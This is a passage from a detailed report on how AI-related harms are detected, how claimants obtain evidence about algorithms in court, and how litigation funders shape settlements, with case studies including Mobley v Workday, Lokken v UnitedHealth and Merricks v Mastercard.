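| RealPage rents | Tenants | ProPublica, and possibly the renters' lawyers before it | Law firms and a nonprofit, for renters |
| Slower iPhones | Phone owners | The maker of a speed test | In the UK, a class representative with a funder |
| FaceApp's filter | Users | The same users | Nobody, in the researchers' account |
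| Air Canada's chatbot | A customer | The same customer | The same customer |

In both cases where the cause was hidden, someone had a large set of data to compare. ProPublica had rental records for a whole neighbourhood, and Poole had speed scores that iPhone owners had uploaded over several years. There may be no such collection for subscription prices. Job applicants face a similar problem, and even the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* could directly observe only his own rejections.

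These four cases are too few to show how often each group finds AI harms. They also leave out every harm that nobody has found.

### Who investigates recorded AI incidents?

Xiao and colleagues looked more broadly, at 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of controversies involving AI and algorithms that volunteers maintain. They read a sample of 200 closely to develop categories of response, then used an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, to label the whole collection. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 87 per cent of the time on what had happened but only 79 per cent on who had done it, so the counts below are approximate.

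Somebody investigated the harm in 357 of the incidents. Regulators and other government bodies led 220 of these investigations, media organisations 77 and AI companies 72, with some overlap. Legal action followed in 176 incidents, or 16.6 per cent of the total, and people received compensation in 65.

The figures show who investigated a harm, not who first noticed it. A regulator may open an investigation because of a newspaper story, as happened in South Korea after the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in schools. Xiao and colleagues write that members of the public, affected users and advocacy groups often gave early warnings. The repository also relies heavily on news reports, so it probably misses small, hidden losses, as the AI Incident Database does.

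People affected by the AI system started many of the legal actions. The researchers count 84 incidents in which affected users sued and 27 in which affected non-users did, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. They later write that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often than the people affected, which contradicts these counts. They have no category for funders, so a funded lawsuit would count under whoever brought it.

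Xiao and colleagues also conclude that cases started by regulators were "far more likely to result in concrete consequences" than private ones. This is plausible because regulators can impose fines and bans, but it is also partly a result of how the researchers classify outcomes. Their "repercussions" category consists mainly of penalties such as fines, bans and criminal charges, and regulators imposed them in 101 of the 114 incidents that had any. Private claimants can't impose fines, and the researchers count settlements and damages separately. Many of the private lawsuits were also unfinished when the study ended. The finding is a reason to value regulators, but it does not show that a private claim would have achieved less in the same case.

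### The corporate fraud benchmark

The best-known evidence on who detects hidden corporate wrongdoing comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined who revealed each of 216 frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Companies' own governance revealed 64 of them, and other people revealed 152, according to Business Ethics (2010).

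| Who revealed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 15% |
| Analysts | 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Business Ethics presents these percentages as shares of all 216 cases, but they add up to about 100 per cent without counting the 64 cases that companies revealed themselves. They are almost certainly shares of the other 152, which means law firms revealed only about five of the frauds.

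That number is striking because Dyck and colleagues drew their sample from a register of securities class actions. Lawyers had sued in these cases, often for very large sums, but had rarely been the first to expose the fraud. Most had presumably acted on what employees, investors or journalists revealed.

Accounting fraud is a useful but loose comparison for AI harms. Short sellers and analysts together found 29 per cent of the frauds, and they had a financial reason to look because news of an accounting fraud can make a company's share price collapse. An £8 overcharge might barely affect the share price, or even raise it while the extra revenue lasts. Auditors check a company's accounts every year but don't usually check whether its algorithm treats customers fairly. With fewer people looking, lawyers might find a larger share of AI harms than they did of frauds, though the total found could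 still be smaller.

Employees are probably the most likely to matter in both settings, because they can see inside the company. They also take serious risks by speaking up. In 82 per cent of cases where the study could name the employee, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

### Searching court records

Some funders look for cases, but mostly among lawsuits that have already been filed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Helps Litigation Funders Mine Court Dockets for Legal Gold* (2024) explains that Legalist's search program, the "truffle sniffer", picks out lawsuits by details such as the court, the judge and the type of case. The company then sends automated messages to the lawyers or claimants. Legalist used the program to find all its cases and managed $901 million.

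Qanlex, another funder, has a similar program called Case Miner, which ranks lawsuits in Latin America and Europe and has sometimes produced more leads than the company could handle. Qanlex invests between $100,000 and $3 million in each case and tends to favour breach of contract claims. Other funders search less. Parabellum Capital told Bloomberg Government that it relied on relationships and waited for people to approach it, while Burford Capital used AI to identify lawyers who handle suitable cases.

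A court docket is a list of the filings in a case, so a program that searches dockets finds claims people have already made. By then, a claimant has noticed a loss, blamed someone for it and chosen a law to sue under. The £8 customers have filed nothing, so a search of court records won't find them.

Docket searches could still uncover some harms that nobody else has found. If fifty people in different towns brought small claims against the same company over its renewal prices, a program might detect a connection that none of them could see. But this requires some victims to sue alone, which the £8 customers will not do.

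In 2024, staff at both Legalist and Qanlex still had to judge the merits of each case themselves. Newer AI models can probably do much more of this work, but even a better model could not find an overcharge in court records that do not mention it.

### Could funders pay for discovery?

The best argument for private detection is that funders could look for harms that haven't reached the courts. They have money, they profit from finding good claims, and algorithms leave evidence that outsiders can sometimes test. A funder could pay researchers to open hundreds of accounts with a subscription service and compare the prices each account is offered. It could also buy or collect consumer complaints and search them for patterns, or reward employees who reveal what the software does.

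Paid audits could make financial sense if they were cheap enough. Suppose that testing one company's prices costs £200,000, and that one test in twenty finds a case like version B of the £8 overcharge. Each discovery then costs an average of £4 million, which raises the funder's outlay from £20 million to £24 million. With average proceeds of £30 million after six years, the funder's return falls from about 7 per cent a year to about 4 per cent. If only one test in fifty succeeds, the funder only breaks even. But if AI agents could act as test customers and cut the cost of each test to £20,000, testing would barely reduce the return at a success rate of one in twenty.

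A bigger difficulty is that a funder does not own what it discovers. Once its claim becomes public, another law firm can file a rival claim with a different funder, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal may choose the rival. The funder that paid for all the unsuccessful tests would then get nothing. This gives funders a reason to wait for journalists or regulators to find harms.

Test accounts may also miss the harm. If an algorithm sets prices using years of a customer's behaviour, a new account will not be offered the same price as a long-time subscriber. Real customers' receipts would be better evidence, and a consumer group might persuade enough people to share them. Complaints are easier to get but less useful, because customers who don't know they were overcharged rarely complain.

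Insiders would solve many of these problems, since an employee may be able to explain in an afternoon what a year-long outside audit could not establish. But rewarding them privately could damage the case. Solicitors in England may not offer witnesses a benefit that depends on their evidence or on the result, and the company's lawyers would attack the credibility of any witness a funder had paid. Public rewards avoid some of this difficulty, and Chicago Booth describes research finding that the SEC's payments to whistleblowers deter financial fraud.

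Omni Bridgeway's seed financing shows that at least one funder will pay for early work on a claim. The expert opinions it covers could help lawyers attribute a loss to an algorithm or identify the law it broke. However, someone must suspect a claim before experts can assess it. It is much harder to know whether funders also pay for audits, complaint data or information from insiders, because a funder has good reason to keep a promising lead secret from its rivals and from the company it may sue.

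## Can claimants get the evidence that an algorithm caused the loss?

Suppose a funder pays for a claim over the £8 overcharge. A few hundred unusual prices may be enough to start the case, but the claimants need more records to win it, and the company holds most of them. American claimants have obtained many such records, usually after years of argument, but they have often failed to get the ones that would show most directly what the system did.

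### What the £8 claim has to prove

The claimants have to show what the pricing system did, what customers would have paid if the company had obeyed the law, and how much the whole class lost.

| What the claimants must prove | Data they need | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Past versions of the algorithm, the data it used, logs of its prices, internal tests | The company or its software supplier |
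| What customers would have paid otherwise | Prices before and after the algorithm arrived, the company's costs, rivals' prices | Mostly the company and its rivals |
| The loss across the class | Billing records | The company, though customers may have receipts |

How much claimants need to know about the system depends on which law the company broke. If it colluded with rivals through shared software, the data that went into the software matters a great deal. If it was a dominant company charging an unfairly high price, its prices and costs may be nearly all the evidence they need.

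The second step is often the hardest. Suppose the average renewal price rose from £60 to £68 in the year the company introduced the algorithm. If its costs also rose by £3 per customer, the company will argue that it would have charged £63 anyway. That would cut the overcharge from £8 to £5 and the total loss in version B from £320 million to £200 million. If the company introduced the algorithm in stages, an economist could compare the prices it set with the prices similar customers paid without it. Rerunning the old algorithm without the unlawful input is more direct, but it requires that version of the algorithm and the data it used at the time.

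Once the claimants have settled those two steps, the billing records should make the total loss fairly easy to calculate.

### How companies resist requests for evidence

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied 13 cases, or groups of related cases, about AI and older automated systems. They began with cases they already knew or found in a legal casebook and news reports, then followed citations and searched with AI legal research tools. This was reasonable because many disputes over evidence appear only in interim orders that are hard to find. But it favours famous and bitterly fought cases, so the study is better evidence of which arguments companies use than of how often those arguments succeed.

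A company may argue that claimants don't need the evidence because a general description of its method is enough, because its own tests already show that the system works, or because a person made the decision and the software only helped. State Farm has used the last argument against Black homeowners who allege that the insurer's software led to greater scrutiny of their claims. It admits to using almost two dozen automated tools but says employees handle each claim at their own discretion. If that is right, there may be no common decision for a class to sue over, and less reason to examine the tools. After receiving about 14,700 pages of documents and taking four depositions of company witnesses, the homeowners still did not know whether anyone had tested the tools for racial bias. In June 2025 the court ordered a second phase of discovery.

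Companies also resist handing over evidence by citing trade secrets, their users' privacy and the burden of searching for it. OpenAI has used all three arguments against the *New York Times* and other newspapers, which accuse it of copying their articles to train its models. In December 2025, the court nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs.

Cen and colleagues think these arguments together put claimants in a circular position, because claimants must explain why they need a record before a court will order its disclosure, but may not be able to do so without seeing it. The researchers call this the "privatization of proof", since the company controls both the evidence and the information needed to justify a request for it.

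A defendant in New Jersey used evidence from a different product to seek the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person's DNA is in a sample. A court in an earlier case had ordered disclosure of the code of a similar program, FST, and an audit found that FST left out some data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. This helped persuade the New Jersey court that TrueAllele's code needed independent review too. Test purchases might provide similar support for the £8 claim. They would only have to give the court a good reason to order disclosure of the company's records, not prove the overcharge.

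### The TrueAllele cases

Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order its disclosure in 21. Courts refused at similar rates whichever legal test they applied for admitting scientific evidence. The three successful requests were among the more recent, and in each, the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

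The figure of 21 in 24 is a poor estimate of the chances of the customers owed £8. All 24 were criminal cases about one program, and courts often relied on each other's rulings. The courts were mainly deciding whether the DNA evidence was reliable enough to use, and published studies of the program partly answer that question. In a civil claim over a pricing algorithm, the parties are disputing the software's behaviour itself. American civil rules also allow discovery of any relevant material that is not privileged, if the request is proportionate. The criminal rulings are still discouraging in one respect, because a person facing prison has a stronger moral claim to see the code than a customer owed £8.

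Some of the successes are also poor guides to lawsuits against private companies. In *K.W. v Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho obtained the training data, the weights and the individual results of a tool that had cut their care budgets. They were suing a state government, which owes people a constitutional duty of fair procedure that a subscription service does not owe its customers.

### What money can buy

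Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and claimants usually lack: the model, the data behind it, internal documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and the technical infrastructure for running tests. A funder can provide most of the last three by hiring experts, renting computers and testing a public system from outside.

A funder can also pay lawyers to persist, which may be just as valuable. In *Kadrey v Meta*, authors sued over the use of pirated books to train Meta's Llama models. A company witness testified that Meta could not find evidence of what it had downloaded, but relevant logs emerged in April 2025. The authors later found a link, in a document they had received, to an internal database that Meta had never searched. The court allowed further discovery in November 2025, five months after it had ruled for Meta on the main question of fair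 use.

Claimants can get old versions of a model, private logs and internal tests only with a court order or the company's consent. Even then, the company may control how claimants use them. The newspapers suing OpenAI spent more than 150 hours searching its training data on machines that OpenAI provided. They then lost their programs and results from one of the machines, and each side blamed the other.

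Money and court orders don't help if the evidence no longer exists. Canadian immigration officials processed visa applications with spreadsheets that they deleted every day. A company usually has to preserve records only once it expects a lawsuit, so if nobody notices an £8 overcharge for four years, the company may have innocently deleted the algorithm that caused it. Sometimes the evidence never existed. Idaho had not tested its budget tool for accuracy or bias. CoreLogic, which screens tenants, recorded race only for applicants it had matched to a criminal record, so nobody could compare the racial makeup of that group with that of all applicants.

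### Substitutes, and a proposed test

Cen and colleagues point out that one kind of access can often replace another. If the subscription service refuses to reveal its algorithm, an economist might be able to work out how it set prices from a full log of prices and customer characteristics. If the logs are gone, running the old algorithm on the old customer data might recreate them.

An algorithm's code may be of little use to claimants without its data. Houston's schools used a secret formula to score teachers, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even after seeing part of the source code. Each score depended on the results of students and teachers across the district and the state. Similarly, when a pricing algorithm learns from every customer, the price it offers one customer depends on data about the others.

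The researchers propose a three-part test for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimants could prove their case with what they already have, and whether they could prove it with everything the company has. The request fails if the answer to the first question is yes or the answer to the second is no. The judge then compares the request with the minimum access that would let the claimants reproduce the harm they allege. The request passes this second part if:

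benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

The benefit is what the claimants would have to spend to get equivalent access by other means. The risk is the company's possible loss, adjusted for its likelihood. In the third part, the company may offer a substitute that is just as useful to the claimants and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

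Suppose the minimum access for the £8 claim is a set of supervised tests. The tests are worth £2 million to the claimants and have a 5 per cent chance of leaking a trade secret worth £10 million. The expected loss from a leak is £500,000, so the ratio of value to risk is four. If the full source code is worth £3 million to the claimants but has a 15 per cent chance of leaking the same secret, the expected loss is £1.5 million and the ratio is two. The claimants would get the tests but not the code.

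A company could not defeat a good claim just by invoking confidentiality, because the second part of the test compares the minimum access with itself, so that access always passes. The calculations are much less convincing, because the company would supply most of the information about risk, and the definition of benefit does not work for past price logs, which claimants could not recreate at any cost. The proposal is best read as a list of sensible questions for a judge.

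### Mobley v Workday

In *Mobley v Workday*, the plaintiffs have struggled to get data showing how hiring software treated different groups. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs. He had little direct evidence at first, but the court let his main claims proceed in July 2024, partly because one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

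In May 2025 the court let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the legal standard at that stage was lenient. The judge then ordered Workday to list the employers that had used its AI to screen applicants, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

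The plaintiffs also wanted Workday's bias-testing data and its customers' records of who applied and what happened to them. Some employers, when asked for these records, referred the plaintiffs to Workday. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused both requests, according to three defence lawyers (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Legal privilege protected the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' records, since it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. She did order Workday to produce documents about its own workforce that relate to federal anti-discrimination rules, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff.

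The ruling on privilege could affect claimants well beyond this case. Maatman and colleagues now advise companies to run their bias tests under lawyers' direction. If companies do, claimants may rarely see the tests that would be most useful to them.

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the claims survived another attempt to dismiss them in June 2026. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to refuse to certify classes that could include millions of applicants, and to break up the group of 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on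 causation. The court has not accepted any of these arguments so far and will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups is a sensible way to estimate what would have happened without the software. But most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so this measure could easily miss a real difference. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Workday successfully resisted a request for its customers' records, which might have supplied that data, and can now point to its absence. This is very close to the circle that Cen and colleagues describe.

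### Lokken v UnitedHealth

The plaintiffs in *Lokken v UnitedHealth* have obtained more evidence, partly because they have to prove less about the software. They allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to deny elderly patients care after they left hospital. UnitedHealth says the program only guides its staff. The insurer's policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the plaintiffs are suing for breach of contract. They mainly have to show that the software replaced the doctors, whether or not its predictions were accurate.

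UnitedHealth asked the court to begin with only the named plaintiffs' cases, which would have delayed any examination of how the program affected everyone else. The court refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request in each of seven disputed categories (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*). UnitedHealth had to produce documents about the program's design and purpose, the savings it expected, its internal AI review board, and the pay and discipline of staff who recommend care. Many of these documents go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the program, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after.

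The judge refused to order disclosure of the program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines because they were not relevant to a claim about a broken promise over who would decide. The judge also refused requests for company-wide financial figures, internal investigations and the disciplinary records of other staff, although Cen and colleagues' table of cases lists everything except the program materials as granted.

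Losing the source code may not hurt the plaintiffs much. They allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the program's prediction and punished those who deviated, which they could prove with emails and performance reviews but not with code. Their best-known statistic, that the program has an error rate of about 90 per cent, is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is based on denials overturned on appeal, and only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal.

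The part of the case most relevant to the £8 claim is how the plaintiffs calculate loss. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human decisions they were promised. On this theory, every policyholder lost a little, even if the program never affected their care. UnitedHealth has produced data on members' premiums but has resisted handing over the pricing bids it submits to the federal Medicare agency. It also wants to use the filed-rate doctrine, a rule that can block lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator.

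The plaintiffs objected that this defence came too late. Georgetown Law's list of filings includes a new answer from UnitedHealth on 4 September 2026, which suggests that the court allowed it. The list runs to 18 September, nearly three years after the case began, and contains no ruling on class certification. No outside funder is publicly known in either *Lokken* or *Mobley*, though there may be one.

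### The EU's new disclosure rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive tackles the circle directly, but only for certain losses. It applies to products companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

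The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If a product is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

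The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Its preamble states that purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. The £8 overcharge, the Facebook users' complaint and the biased hiring tool are therefore outside it. Small losses of the kinds it covers count, because the Directive drops the old €500 minimum for property damage. If a faulty update deleted a million people's family photos, those people could claim under the Directive.

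The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people get evidence about high-risk AI systems in a wider range of claims, possibly including those by rejected job applicants. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Disclosure in the UK, and what a regulator can demand

In the UK, the £8 claim would depend on the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which decides what documents each side must disclose. Disclosure is not automatic, and the Tribunal limits it to what is necessary and proportionate. It can restrict trade secrets to a "confidentiality ring" of named lawyers and experts, which makes secrecy a weaker reason to refuse disclosure.

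English courts have already handled a dispute over access to evidence about an algorithm. Foundem, a price-comparison site, brought a competition case against Google, which wanted to rely on confidential documents about its search ranking without showing them to Foundem's expert, who worked in search optimisation. In 2020 a High Court judge told Google to let the expert see the documents or stop relying on them.

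Timing is likely to be a bigger problem. The Tribunal can order disclosure before certification, and even before a claim begins, but most disclosure comes later, after the representative has had to propose a way to measure the loss. The Tribunal could take the inexpensive step of ordering a random sample first. The price histories of 10,000 customers might show whether the claim was worth pursuing, without revealing the algorithm. In *Zubulake v UBS Warburg*, an employment case, a US court similarly had the bank search a sample of old backup tapes before deciding about the rest.

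Regulators can get information much earlier than claimants, who would normally have to litigate for years to get anything comparable. The CMA can demand documents once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of competition law, and it can demand information for a study of a whole market without suspecting anyone. It does not need a class, a funder or an estimate of the loss. It can also require the few technology companies it has designated under a 2024 law to test or demonstrate their systems.

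Findings by public bodies can then help private claimants. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, and for almost two years no human was involved. The state's auditor reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent involved no fraud. None of the people accused could have done such a review alone, and a federal appeals court relied on the 93 per cent figure when it let a lawsuit over the system continue. In *Lokken*, the judge cited a Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care had more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict. She also ordered the company to give the plaintiffs its documents about government investigations into that use of AI.

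UK claimants would get less from a regulator's file. They cannot see the confessions that companies make in return for leniency, and they have to wait until an investigation ends for some of the other material. But if the CMA formally decides that the subscription service broke competition law, the £8 customers can bring a follow-on claim, in which they only have to prove that the breach caused their loss and how much they lost.

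## Who decides when a funded case settles, and for how much?

Once the £8 customers have the company's records, or seem likely to get them, both sides can better predict the result of a trial and may prefer to settle. In a UK opt-out case, the class representative and the company agree the terms, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal decides whether to approve them. The funder has no formal vote, but its money and contract affect which offers the representative can afford to refuse.

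### The range of possible settlements

*AI and the law* (2024) sets out the standard economic model, in which a claimant will accept any settlement above the expected award minus its own trial costs, and a defendant will pay any amount below the expected award plus its own trial costs.

Suppose version B of the £8 claim is ready for trial. The customers would receive £320 million if they won, and both sides put the chance of that at 50 per cent, so the expected award is £160 million. A trial would cost the customers' side another £10 million and the company another £15 million. If we ignore the rule that the loser pays the winner's costs, the customers should accept any settlement above £150 million and the company should pay anything up to £175 million.

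A small disagreement about the customers' chance of winning can remove this range. If the company's lawyers put that chance at 40 per cent, the company will pay at most £143 million, which is less than the other side will accept, so the case goes to trial. Disclosure makes settlement more likely when it leads both sides to similar estimates.

### How a funder changes the range

A funder's most important effect is to make the threat of a trial believable. If the customers' side had only £2 million left and no funder, it could not pay for the trial, and the company could offer far less than £150 million.

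The funder's fee can also make the class better off refusing the company's highest offer. Suppose the funder takes the first £60 million of any recovery, three times the £20 million it committed, and pays for the trial out of that commitment. If the company offers its maximum of £175 million, the class gets £115 million. At trial the class has an even chance of receiving £260 million, worth £130 million on average. The trial is worth more to the class because it pays no fee if it loses, whereas the fee is certain if it settles.

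The funder has the opposite incentive. A trial would cost it another £10 million and give it an even chance of receiving £60 million, so its expected gain is £20 million. If its contract entitles it to the first £60 million of a settlement, it would rather settle for £21 million today, although the class would get nothing. The table compares this contract with one that pays the funder 30 per cent.

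| | Funder takes the first £60 million | Funder takes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Least the class should accept | £190 million | £160 million |
| Least the funder should accept | £20 million | £127 million |
| Most the company should pay | £175 million | £175 million |

Under the first contract, the class and the company cannot agree on a figure, though the funder would accept almost any amount. Under the second, all three would accept a settlement between £160 million and £175 million. The calculation assumes that each side cares only about its average outcome and that the Tribunal allows the full fee. A cautious class representative might accept less to avoid the risk of losing.

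The company can also use what it knows about the funding. If it knows the budget, it can drag out the case until the money runs low. If it knows the fee rises every six months, it can make an offer shortly before the next increase. Even without seeing the contract, it may guess these terms from similar cases.

### What economic models predict

*The Effect of Third-Party Funding of Plaintiffs on Settlement* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2019) studies cash loans to Americans suing over personal injuries. The borrower repays the loan only out of what she recovers, and her lawyer pays the legal costs in return for a share of the recovery. She knows what a court would award if she won, while the defendant knows the terms of the loan but only the range of possible awards. The borrower makes one settlement demand, which the defendant can accept or reject.

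Suppose awards are spread evenly between $20,000 and $180,000, the plaintiff has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a trial would cost the defendant $30,000. Without a loan, a plaintiff with the smallest claim demands $40,000 and one with the largest demands $120,000. The defendant must reject high demands fairly often, because otherwise every plaintiff would make them, so some cases go to trial. A small loan leads to more trials, for the same reason the £60 million fee made the class hold out for more.

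A very large repayment has the opposite effect. If the lender will receive everything, the plaintiff keeps only her cash advance whether she settles or goes to trial, so a strong claim no longer gives her a reason to hold out. In the model, all plaintiffs then demand $80,000, the average expected award plus the defendant's trial costs, and every case settles. This result requires the plaintiff to keep control of the case, because a lender in control would bargain much as she would have without a loan.

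Daughety and Reinganum also considered a situation closer to a dispute about an algorithm, in which the defendant knows better than the plaintiff whether it will lose. In that version of their model, funding does not change how often cases settle.

Both versions of the model predict that funding will not make defendants more careful beforehand, because their expected costs stay the same. But the model assumes people can sue without a funder because their lawyers work for a share of the winnings. The £8 customers cannot, so the prediction about care does not apply to them.

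*Financing the litigation arms race* (Antill and Grenadier, 2023) models a lawsuit as it unfolds. The defendant can spend money on the case to avoid a large payment that would itself destroy some value, as might happen if a company had to sell a good business cheaply to raise cash. Funding strengthens the claimant, which increases these losses, but it also discourages the defendant from spending so much on the case, so the two sides together can end up better or worse off. The model also suggests that funding does not necessarily encourage risky, frivolous lawsuits.

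*What if litigation funding reduces litigation?*, an opinion article in The Hill, uses this model to argue that funding is likely to shorten cases. The model's mixed results don't justify that much confidence, and one of the article's two writers, William Marra, works for a funder. The article does acknowledge that Antill and Grenadier left out what the defendant did before the lawsuit. When they write about deterrence, they mean deterring expensive tactics in court, not the original harm.

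Marra and Suneal Bedi argue from their own research that funding also discourages companies from breaking contracts with partners too poor to sue. This appears to contradict Daughety and Reinganum, but the two models start from different assumptions. Funding may only change how the parties bargain if the victim could sue anyway, but it creates a new threat when the victim, like the £8 customers, could not sue without it.

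### Do funded cases last longer?

A University of Iowa study of 63 funded lawsuits, published in the *Corporate and Business Law Journal* according to Bloomberg Law, found that funded cases lasted longer and that courts dismissed fewer of them. This seems to contradict the idea that funding shortens cases, but Bloomberg Law's short summary does not identify the comparison group. A fair comparison would use unfunded cases of the same type, size and age, in the same courts.

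Funded cases may also last longer because courts dismiss fewer of them, and dismissals usually come early. Suppose a dismissed case lasts one year and any other case lasts three. If courts dismiss 40 per cent of unfunded cases and 20 per cent of funded ones, unfunded cases last 2.2 years on average and funded cases last 2.6, even though funding has not delayed any of them.

Funders' screening of cases could explain the difference in dismissals even if their money has no effect. IMF Australia backed only about one in seven of the cases it considered, according to Abrams's Cato Institute essay. Timing also complicates the comparison, because a funder that joins after the judge has refused to dismiss a case has avoided the stage where the case was most likely to fail.

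Abrams describes the ideal experiment as legalising funding in one state while keeping it illegal in an otherwise identical one. Researchers may now be able to do something similar in reverse by comparing lawsuits in North Carolina, which has banned funding, with those in similar states (Banham, 2026, *North Carolina Banned Litigation Funding but Other States not Following Suit*). The comparison would work less well if funded claimants sued in other states instead.

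*Litigation finance at trial* (2026), which combines a model with data, also concludes that funding systematically increases spending on lawsuits and may add to courts' workloads. The extra spending could produce better evidence about an algorithm or just more argument about it.

### Merricks v Mastercard

The best example of a funder and a representative disagreeing over a settlement is *Merricks v Mastercard*. Walter Merricks sued in 2016 on behalf of about 44 million people, nearly every adult who had lived in the UK between 1992 and 2008. The European Commission had found that some card payment fees were unlawful. Merricks argued that shops had passed these fees on through higher prices, so even people who paid in cash had lost money.

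The claim is usually valued at £14 billion, which includes interest up to September 2016, but it grew as more interest accumulated. The High Court's *Innsworth Capital v Competition Appeal Tribunal* (2026) quotes the Tribunal's statement that the settlement was under 1.2 per cent of the claim as revised in late 2022. That puts the revised claim at more than £16.6 billion.

Merricks settled for £200 million after the Tribunal had ruled that substantial parts of the claim had been brought too late. By then he was also struggling to show that the unlawful fees had cost shoppers anything. He signed the agreement on 3 December 2024, according to Monckton Chambers' *Merricks’ success in collective settlement proceedings* (2026). His funder, Innsworth, had spent more than £41 million and wanted to continue the case.

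The Tribunal approved the settlement over Innsworth's objection. It thought Merricks was unlikely to win much more than £200 million at trial and that Mastercard would not have offered better terms at the time. In Legal Futures' *Tribunal approves landmark £200m Mastercard settlement*, Merricks said he had hoped to recover more but had got "the best amount possible".

The next dispute was over how to divide the money. Innsworth proposed offering every class member an equal share of the £200 million, about £4.50 each. Hardly anyone would have claimed so little, and Innsworth wanted £179 million of what was left. It based that figure on three times the nearly £60 million it said it had agreed to provide.

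The Tribunal instead set aside £100 million for the people who claimed. Statistical advice suggested that about 5 per cent of the class, or 2.2 million people, would claim if the payment were £45. The Tribunal also capped each payment at £70 in case fewer people claimed. It used its estimate of Innsworth's spending to divide the money as follows.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Class members who claim | £100 million |
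| Innsworth, to repay its spending | About £45.5 million |
| Innsworth, as profit | About £22.5 million |
| Minor costs, then extra claims by class members, then charity | About £32 million |

Innsworth would receive about 1.5 times what it had spent. The Tribunal chose this return mainly because the case had gone badly for the class. The Tribunal also guaranteed this payment, so Innsworth did not have to depend on class members failing to claim.

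Innsworth asked the High Court to overturn the division. It complained that it would make a profit of about £23 million while an unconnected charity might get £30 million or more (Fountain Court, *Landmark litigation funding challenge given permission to proceed*, 2026). It also wanted extra money to cover a debt to Colfax, the original funder, which had pulled out in 2017 after the Tribunal first refused certification.

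Innsworth's best argument was that the Tribunal had misread Australian evidence about funders' returns. The Tribunal had noted that one large funder typically made between 1.2 and 1.9 times its investment. Those figures were for profit alone, so the total returns were 2.2 to 2.9 times the investment. At 2.2 times, Innsworth would have received about £100 million.

In June 2026 the High Court accepted that the Tribunal had probably made this mistake but dismissed the challenge. It held that the class's poor result mattered far more than the Australian figures, and that Innsworth's guaranteed payment was not comparable with a typical funder's. It also said that Innsworth had agreed to pay Colfax out of its own profit, and that the charity would get only what was left over. This reasoning is persuasive, though the mistake concerned the Australian figures, which were the only ones on actual returns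 among the factors the Tribunal listed, and Innsworth had refused to disclose its own returns.

Innsworth had also begun a private arbitration against Merricks, claiming he had not used his best endeavours to maximise Innsworth's return. It has now dropped that claim and accepted £62.6 million plus interest, according to Legal Futures' *Merricks and funder settle with consumers set for Mastercard money*. Merricks expects to pay each claimant between £45 and £70 in the first half of 2027. After Innsworth is paid, enough remains for roughly 3 million claims at £45, or about 7 per cent of the class. If more people claim, each will get less.

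### What the case teaches funders and companies

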